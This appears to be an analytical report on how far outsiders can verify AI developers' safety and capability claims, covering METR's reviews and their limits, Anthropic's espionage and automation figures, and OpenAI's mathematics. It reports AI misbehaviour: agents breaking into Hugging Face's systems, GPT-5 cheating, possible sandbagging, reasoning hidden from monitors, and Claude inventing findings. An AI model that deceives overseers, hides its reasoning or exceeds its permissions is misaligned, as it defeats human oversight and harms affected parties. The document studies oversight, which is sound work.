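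Developers can also argue that more outside access brings risks. Each additional evaluator with an unprotected model gives someone another opportunity to steal or misuse it, so companies usually choose a few evaluators and impose strict conditions. Paying people to report flaws, and ordinary research after release, may reveal many of the same problems at lower cost.

The critics' best reply is that most of the omissions have little to do with these concerns. It is hard to see how an attacker could use a confidence interval, the number of runs or the average score of human experts. For the virology test, each of the three companies left out something that at least one competitor had published without apparent harm. Large companies also have the resources to report these details. Blankvoort and colleagues found that small open-source teams had written good training data summaries, though describing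 a set of safety tests is a different task.

McCaslin and colleagues also cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. AI developers may have nothing comparable to hide, but outsiders can't tell whether information missing from a system card is a trade secret, a dangerous detail or a bad result.

For details that really are sensitive, the most practical solution is a statement from a third party. Some evaluators, including METR, already see material that developers do not publish. The value of such a statement depends on the evaluator's access, because an evaluator who had three days and a few selected documents could truthfully write that it had found no problems. The card should also state what the evaluator saw, how long it had, who paid it and whether the company could change the statement.

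## METR's reviews: outside checks on information the developer controls

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Its reviews give the public some information about material that developers do not publish, but the developer decides what METR receives and usually has some say over what METR publishes.

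### Funding and access

METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, and the UK's AI Security Institute also supports it. A small part of its income comes from advising the EU's AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, points out that METR has to compete with those developers for staff using donated money.

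METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three are about DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, so every listed report on an OpenAI or Anthropic model involved the company.

To get this access, METR has to keep secrets. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

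### GPT-5: tests and written assurances

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR evaluated whether the model posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR could measure the model's abilities and use AI to search its written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this search helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also revealed many cases of cheating.

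Both results depend on facts that METR could not test. For example, if a developer has trained a model to keep certain thoughts out of its written reasoning, their absence there is weak evidence that the model doesn't have them. METR therefore asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities and the search results were not misleading, but they came from the company being assessed.

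A company that gives a false written answer risks being found out, but the risk is smaller when the public can't read the answer. Lucas Sato of METR said in a forum comment that the published report left out details and wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he considered OpenAI's review of the text reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight. He also clarified that METR had tested GPT-5-Thinking, and agreed that the report should have said so.

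METR stated similar terms in later evaluations. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning the model has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled human that long. It also relied on the untested premise that the model's architecture and training incentives had not changed in important ways, which testers could hardly establish by running the model.

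The approval rule still applied to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, though METR could test more. METR (2026) reports having access to the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version (presumably one without some safeguards), a guide to OpenAI's own harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire.

### Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed a developer's argument that its models are safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report on 28 October 2025, along with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

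For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and sample data from earlier tests. It also interviewed Anthropic employees, and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic completed an assurance checklist, and the review includes the checklist's questions but not Anthropic's answers.

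Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the public's interest outweighed the company's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified on balance, but asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in training computation. Readers still can't see the figure, but METR has seen it and found that it supports the conclusion.

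METR graded 16 of the report's claims. It agreed with 14, including the main one, and "mostly" agreed with two:

- Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might not need to write down simple reasoning about a bad goal, so monitors could miss it.
- Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next. METR thought the tests could have missed "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, though it considered this unlikely.

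METR also disputed smaller points. Anthropic had treated the fact that Opus 4 was easy to trick into misbehaving as a sign of its limits. METR said this was barely any evidence about how reliable the model is on complex tasks. Anthropic had also argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since people would then use it less. METR answered that a misaligned model might prefer to escape notice and wait for a better opportunity.

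An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three and nine. Anthropic had fixed some of the issues by then, so the review also improved the report.

Revisions can also make a review hard to follow. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 twice, first the version of 11 February 2026 and then a revision it received on 3 March. When METR (2026) published both reviews, it still expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March text. In May, METR (2026) again expected a public update when it published its review of Anthropic's section on automated research. Both times, METR promised a further review if the public version differed significantly from the text it had reviewed.

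METR wrote two reviews for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a more awkward finding for Anthropic than anything in the 2025 review.

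METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the same private data to assess how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

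Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the evidence is commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. His second reason is serious. Still, although METR saw far more in this project than in the 2025 review, its readers saw a much smaller share of the important evidence.

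### The Hugging Face records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in unusual detail.

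| Evidence | What OpenAI supplied | What METR lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages | 1.2 million entries, containing over 70,000 messages and files | Messages sent through other channels |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' raw reasoning | Small parts of most transcripts, and the times of individual actions |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 of free use | The main model in the incident, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either |
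| Staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers | |
| OpenAI's infrastructure | Further data on request | Direct access |

METR tested whether the transcripts were complete by taking 100 random messages and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. For other claims, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. OpenAI also attested that nothing critical was missing between 26 June and 6 July, a period from which METR saw one transcript.

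The visit was originally going to last two days. At that stage METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the limits of this sample in its drafts, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts found with a much simpler search. If METR had published after two days, it would have described a sample selected for the most incriminating activity.

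The team could not read everything in six days because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. It relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse the evidence, and they made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so it was one of the models under investigation. METR did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied.

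OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six resemble ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the incident. The scope excluded several important subjects: whether the incident was part of a pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI also chose the period covered, which ended on 13 July, although the company has said that agents continued to compromise its infrastructure after that date.

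Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as the outside researchers. METR had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims. But OpenAI had drawn on METR's work, so any agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Hugging Face's account is more independent because its staff reconstructed about 17,600 actions from their own logs. METR's transcripts support Hugging Face's report that it cut off the agents on 13 July, the one point on which the records can be compared directly. Otherwise the two accounts mostly cover different things, since Hugging Face's logs can't show the agents' reasoning and METR did not examine the damage.

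OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in its private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR marks the paraphrases and states at the top of the report that the text notes any other removals important to METR's conclusions.

This was still much less than METR wants. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In August, METR had the transcripts and could interview staff, but it could not run every model involved or search the training data.

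### What makes a review informative

A favourable review is evidence of safety only if the reviewer would probably have reached a different verdict on an unsafe model. Suppose that a reviewer clears 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A clearance then favours "safe" by 4.5 to 1, and a reader who started with even odds should be 82% confident. The developer can weaken this evidence in several ways:

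- **It limits the questions.** If the danger lies outside the agreed scope, the reviewer is equally likely to clear a safe and an unsafe model, so the clearance is worth nothing.
- **It softens the text.** If the developer can talk the reviewer out of half of all unfavourable verdicts, 95% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones get a clearance. The ratio falls to 1.6 to 1, and the reader should be only 61% confident.
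- **It blocks publication.** If the developer can veto a bad review but not change it, a clearance that does appear is still worth 4.5 to 1. But the public loses the warning, because a bad review would have favoured "unsafe" by 8 to 1. Readers can recover it only if they know that the review took place and treat the silence as a bad result.

A review is informative only if its questions cover the danger and the reviewer has enough raw records and time to find it. The reviewer must also be free to publish the conclusions and disclose what information is missing.

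| Condition | GPT-5, August 2025 | Anthropic's report, October 2025 | Hugging Face, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | METR's tests and checklist | Anthropic's claims, with METR's follow-up questions | Seven agreed questions, with dates set by OpenAI |
| Raw records | The model's reasoning, but only written answers on other matters | Unredacted report and sample data | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages |
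| Time | Interim report six days before publication | Several rounds of drafts | Six days instead of two |
| Freedom to publish | OpenAI reviewed the text | METR published its disagreements, but not the checklist answers | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Disclosure of what was withheld | General description | Marked in the report and judged by METR | Summary at the top and notes in the text |

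The Hugging Face investigation had the best records, but its scope excluded several of the questions that matter most for future safety. The 2025 review of Anthropic's report gave the most detail about redactions, but it started from Anthropic's own argument. Readers of the GPT-5 review had the least information because they could not see the wording of the assurances.

### Dependence on continued access

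METR needs developers to invite it back, so critics can reasonably suspect it of softening its findings. Some of the best evidence for this suspicion is in a footnote to METR's own report on Hugging Face. METR writes there that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that it did not want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. It admits that these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction.

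METR nevertheless stands by its substantive claims and conclusions. It refuses payment, which removes one reason to please a developer, and it said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, which shows that it will publish an unwelcome finding. But in both that review and the one from 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. METR may well have been right, but neither case shows what a developer would do if METR concluded that the developer's models were too dangerous to use.

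The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government, so it can pass on results without publishing them. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. Officials can then act on details that would be dangerous to publish. The institute also publishes some of its work, including an incident report, cited by METR, on agents' unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests. But when results go only to governments, readers don't get even a redaction summary like METR's. The institute also helps fund METR, so the two organisations are not entirely separate.

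### The embedded-evaluator pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Both pledges are voluntary, unlike the Illinois audits.

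Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and it already ran a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

In October Anthropic announced much stronger terms for METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

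Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom than METR. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need its approval to publish. METR's heavily redacted November report can't be used to judge the new terms, because McCandlish described that project as separate from the pledge.

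OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is not yet final.
- **Apollo Research** will spend four months on whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports.
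- **Transluce** will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. They are short pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, and who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, also see the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI calls this the first phase, so the terms may still improve.

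Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could keep important facts out of the reports when employees are the only source for them. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

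## Three company claims and how far outsiders can check them

METR spent six days scrutinizing the Hugging Face records, but few company claims get that much outside scrutiny. Most appear on the company's own website, and journalists repeat them the same day. Anthropic published an espionage report and a research-automation figure this way, and OpenAI published a large batch of mathematics. None of this had been peer-reviewed, but outsiders can check some of it far better than the rest.

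### The espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a spying operation that used its own AI model. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimated that the AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

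Anthropic said that Claude often overstated its findings or made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic's investigators presumably did too. Anthropic also said that it can see only how people use Claude. That evidence alone can't establish its claim that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns" in other companies' leading models.

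The 13-page document has a diagram and two timelines but no technical indicators, which are traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that defenders can look for in their own records. Security researchers complained about this because, without indicators, nobody else can search for the same intruders or connect them to a known group. Anthropic also names no victims and gives no evidence for blaming China.

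In Anthropic's defence, the attackers mostly used widely available software, so fingerprints of their tools might have identified very little. The company also says it notified affected organisations and shared information with authorities and industry partners. The victims could compare the account with their own logs, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. None appears to have published such a comparison, and the 80 to 90% figure seems to have no independent public confirmation.

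The 80 to 90% figure is best read as a rough judgement, because Anthropic does not define what it measures. Anthropic says it looked at the pace and number of requests and at patterns of activity. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, Claude's share would be between 86% (60 of 70 minutes) and 99% (240 of 242). In its shorter web version, which has the same title, Anthropic mentions perhaps four to six critical human decisions per campaign and thousands of AI requests at the peak. Measured by number of actions, the AI's share would be above 99%. Measured by importance, it could be far lower, since people decided whether to go ahead with an intrusion and what to steal.

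The claim became broader as people repeated it. The full document gives the AI's share of "tactical operations", and the web version gives its share of "the campaign". In the trade press, SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) described it as a share of the "intrusion lifecycle". The law firm Paul, Weiss began its summary with "According to Anthropic's report" but then stated the percentage as fact. Anthropic also first wrote on the web that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". A reader comparing the two versions might have noticed the mismatch, but only Anthropic had the logs that showed which was right.

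The basic story is more believable because it was awkward for Anthropic to admit that spies had used its product. But the company also used the case to argue that Claude is crucial for cyber defence and to advise security teams to adopt AI, and both messages are more persuasive if the attack seems more dramatic.

In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues attribute such findings to "security analyses by AI companies". They write that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools "to assist in cyber operations", which is a much weaker claim than "execute 80–90%". A company is well placed to know that spies misused its accounts, so its word is reasonable evidence for the weaker claim.

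### What "leads 26%" means

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure describes work done entirely inside Anthropic, unlike the espionage campaign, whose victims have their own records.

"Leads" is a level on a scale that Epoch AI developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 the AI "collaborates": it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads": it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. An AL5 system would also find the problem, decide what to do about it and put the solution into use. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

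IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, describes in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude analyzed how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI they used. A separate Claude model then assigned the levels.

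Anthropic's model therefore collected and graded the evidence about its own contribution. Using a separate rater helps a little, but two versions of Claude may overlook the same things. The records could also favour the AI, because an agent logs nearly everything it does, while a researcher who solves the hard part on a walk may leave no record of it in Slack.

Even a fairly good rater can distort the share. Suppose Claude really led 15% of the work, and the rater recognised 90% of those cases but also graded 15% of the rest as "leads". It would report 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 26%. The February figure is some evidence against an error this large, because a rater with the same error rates would have reported at least 15% then too. However, raters make most of their mistakes near the line between two levels, and fewer tasks were probably near it in February, so the rater may have made fewer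 mistakes then. People could measure the error by regrading a few hundred tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

Readers also can't infer much about speed from the 26% share. In its system card, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, which is consistent with that share. If the 26% were a share of working time, and that work now took no time while everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. If the 64% of work at the "collaborates" level also took half as long, research would go 1 / (0.10 + 0.32), or about 2.4 times as fast. Both cases fit the published index, so readers can't tell from it whether progress has doubled. Both also ignore waiting time, and many experiments take days to run on a computer whether a person or an AI designed them.

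Outsiders cannot redo the rating without Anthropic's internal records. METR used private data to assess the research speed-up, but the public version of its assessment is heavily redacted. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor key metrics, so they may eventually check the index. OpenAI has published similar measurements of its own research and calls them "still preliminary". That description would also fit Anthropic's figure.

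Many news reports were less cautious. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the "clearest indication yet" that AI can help speed up the development of future models, although the index does not measure speed. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* cited the Washington Post on the findings of an "internal review". That description is accurate, but readers would probably not guess from it that Claude did the reviewing.

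An assessor can't tell from Anthropic's incentives which way the estimate is likely to be wrong. A high number makes Claude look valuable, and the company was two months away from selling shares to the public. It also supports the call for a slower pace of development that Dario Amodei had published five days earlier. But a high number invites questions about whether the company is losing control of its research.

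### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof is different because the evidence is in the proof itself. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced them, using on average about as much computing power per result as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough.

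Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean. A Lean proof states the definitions, the theorem and every step in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier steps, the definitions and a few basic axioms, regardless of who wrote it or how plausible the argument looks. An author who can't yet fill a gap marks it with the word "sorry", which anyone can search for. When OpenAI released ten results in August, Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry".

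Anyone who has the files can rerun the check and find out whether the proof is valid, regardless of who wrote it or what they stood to gain. When a journal referee checks a proof instead, readers have to trust that the referee was careful.

An even larger claim in November put this to the test. One day after Anthropic's stock market launch, its mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The timing could hardly have been more suspicious. But Alpöge had released 17 million lines of Lean, and according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checkers had accepted every step. Mathematicians are still working through a rival draft of about 900 pages,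 which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier. (The comparison is a little unfair, since Masullo had not finished writing.)

### What Lean leaves open

Lean checks the theorem in the file, which may differ from the theorem in the announcement. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone writes a faulty definition that counts every odd number as prime, the proof takes one line, because any even number n is 1 + (n − 1) and both parts are odd. Lean will accept this proof, even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture. A person still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, although this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

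The accompanying paper can also differ from the Lean file. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that they do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the proof people have been trying to understand is not the one the computer checked.

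Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on these problems, had missed. Lean would have accepted formal versions of the proofs in those papers.

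There is also a dispute over credit for the Navier-Stokes work. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem, and they alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies it. Alpöge also has a stake because he works for a competitor, and the Lean file can't settle the dispute.

It is just as hard to tell from a finished proof how much people helped the model. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), OpenAI used a single standard prompt for most of the October problems but made exceptions, including for its best-known result. It summarised the model's reasoning for only ten results. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that an independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI had wanted AI companies to publish all their prompts and the models' reasoning.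 Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model had chosen them itself.

### What mathematicians have found so far

By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers have to check the rest.

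The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which had ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes from repairing proofs to fixing an outdated citation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit had found the problems, while Infobae credits experts with finding the sign error.

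These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that is not an error rate, since nobody had properly read most of the others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and considered seven of them relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

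Unclear writing makes OpenAI's results slower to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes how a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, which would have spared readers much of this work.

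The best-studied result is the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". Under the full Riemann hypothesis, every non-trivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI says its model proved a weaker statement, that none has a real part above 7/8. A second manuscript presents an argument for the looser limit of 11/12. Human experts had worked through the proof by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

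kwnorton (2026), in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, adds some details that most headlines left out. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech believed that the 11/12 manuscript was correct, but he and others were still reviewing it on 22 October. The proof builds on techniques that Dunn had helped develop, so he is unusually well qualified to judge it, though not entirely disinterested. People had also edited that manuscript to make it more readable.

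Alpöge later gave a Lean proof of the full hypothesis, that every non-trivial zero has real part 1/2. This rules out non-trivial zeros with real part above 7/8 or 11/12, so it confirms the conclusions of both OpenAI manuscripts even if one of their arguments has a gap.

The hardest of OpenAI's mathematical claims to check came later in October, when the company said its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. Until they release it, the claim is no easier for outsiders to check than a result on a secret in-house benchmark.

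### Failed attempts and the incentive to publish

Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Unlike in the earlier example of the repeated safety test, these failures don't affect whether a theorem proved in Lean is true.

For manuscripts without Lean proofs, failed attempts matter. Suppose that a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and produces a plausible but wrong proof for the other 3,700. If the company's checks catch 98% of the wrong proofs, 74 still get through, and a fifth of the 374 published results are false. The real share is probably much lower, because many failed attempts end without a claimed proof. But outsiders can't estimate that share without knowing what happened in the other attempts. They would also need those attempts to judge how good the model is at mathematics in general.

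OpenAI had good commercial reasons to publish a large number. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes mathematics as an unusual form of marketing for both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, reportedly at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. The Hindustan Times headline went on to say that AI had "just cracked hundreds more". International Business Times wrote of "claiming" breakthroughs, which was safer at the time because the advisory group had not endorsed the findings. The group called the release the beginning of the work of understanding them.

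### A ranking, and how to word each claim

The mathematics needs two places in the ranking because the manuscripts with Lean proofs are so much easier to check than the others.

| Rank | Claim | What the public has | Who could check the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mathematics with a Lean proof | The whole proof in a form a computer can check | Specialists, for the formal statement and novelty |
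| 2 | Mathematics without one | The whole argument, often badly written | Specialists with weeks or months to spare |
| 3 | Claude "leads" 26% | The scale and an outline of the method | Evaluators with access to Anthropic's records |
| 4 | AI did 80 to 90% of the espionage | A description and two example timelines | Anthropic, and victims or authorities for some parts |

The automation figure ranks third, just ahead of the percentage given for Claude's part in the espionage campaign. It ranks higher because Anthropic can repeat the measurement and evaluators can regrade a sample, whereas the campaign is over and Anthropic has the best records of what Claude did. It is easier to confirm that some intrusions took place, since any one of the victims could do so.

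A careful assessment report could use wording like this:

- **Mathematics with a Lean proof:** "An OpenAI model produced a proof that the Lean checker accepts. Independent mathematicians have confirmed that the formal statement matches the conjecture. OpenAI has not fully documented the human contribution." The second sentence needs names, and the report should leave it out if nobody has done that work.
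- **Mathematics without one:** "OpenAI has published a claimed proof by an unreleased model. As of 30 November 2026, it had no Lean proof, and no independent specialist had publicly confirmed it." The date is essential because the status of these manuscripts can change within a day.
- **The automation figure:** "Anthropic estimates that in August 2026 Claude could do most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic used Claude to make the ratings, and the figure does not measure how much faster the research went."
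- **The espionage report:** "Anthropic reported that a group it links to the Chinese state used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. By the company's own estimate, the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic has not published the evidence needed to check that share."
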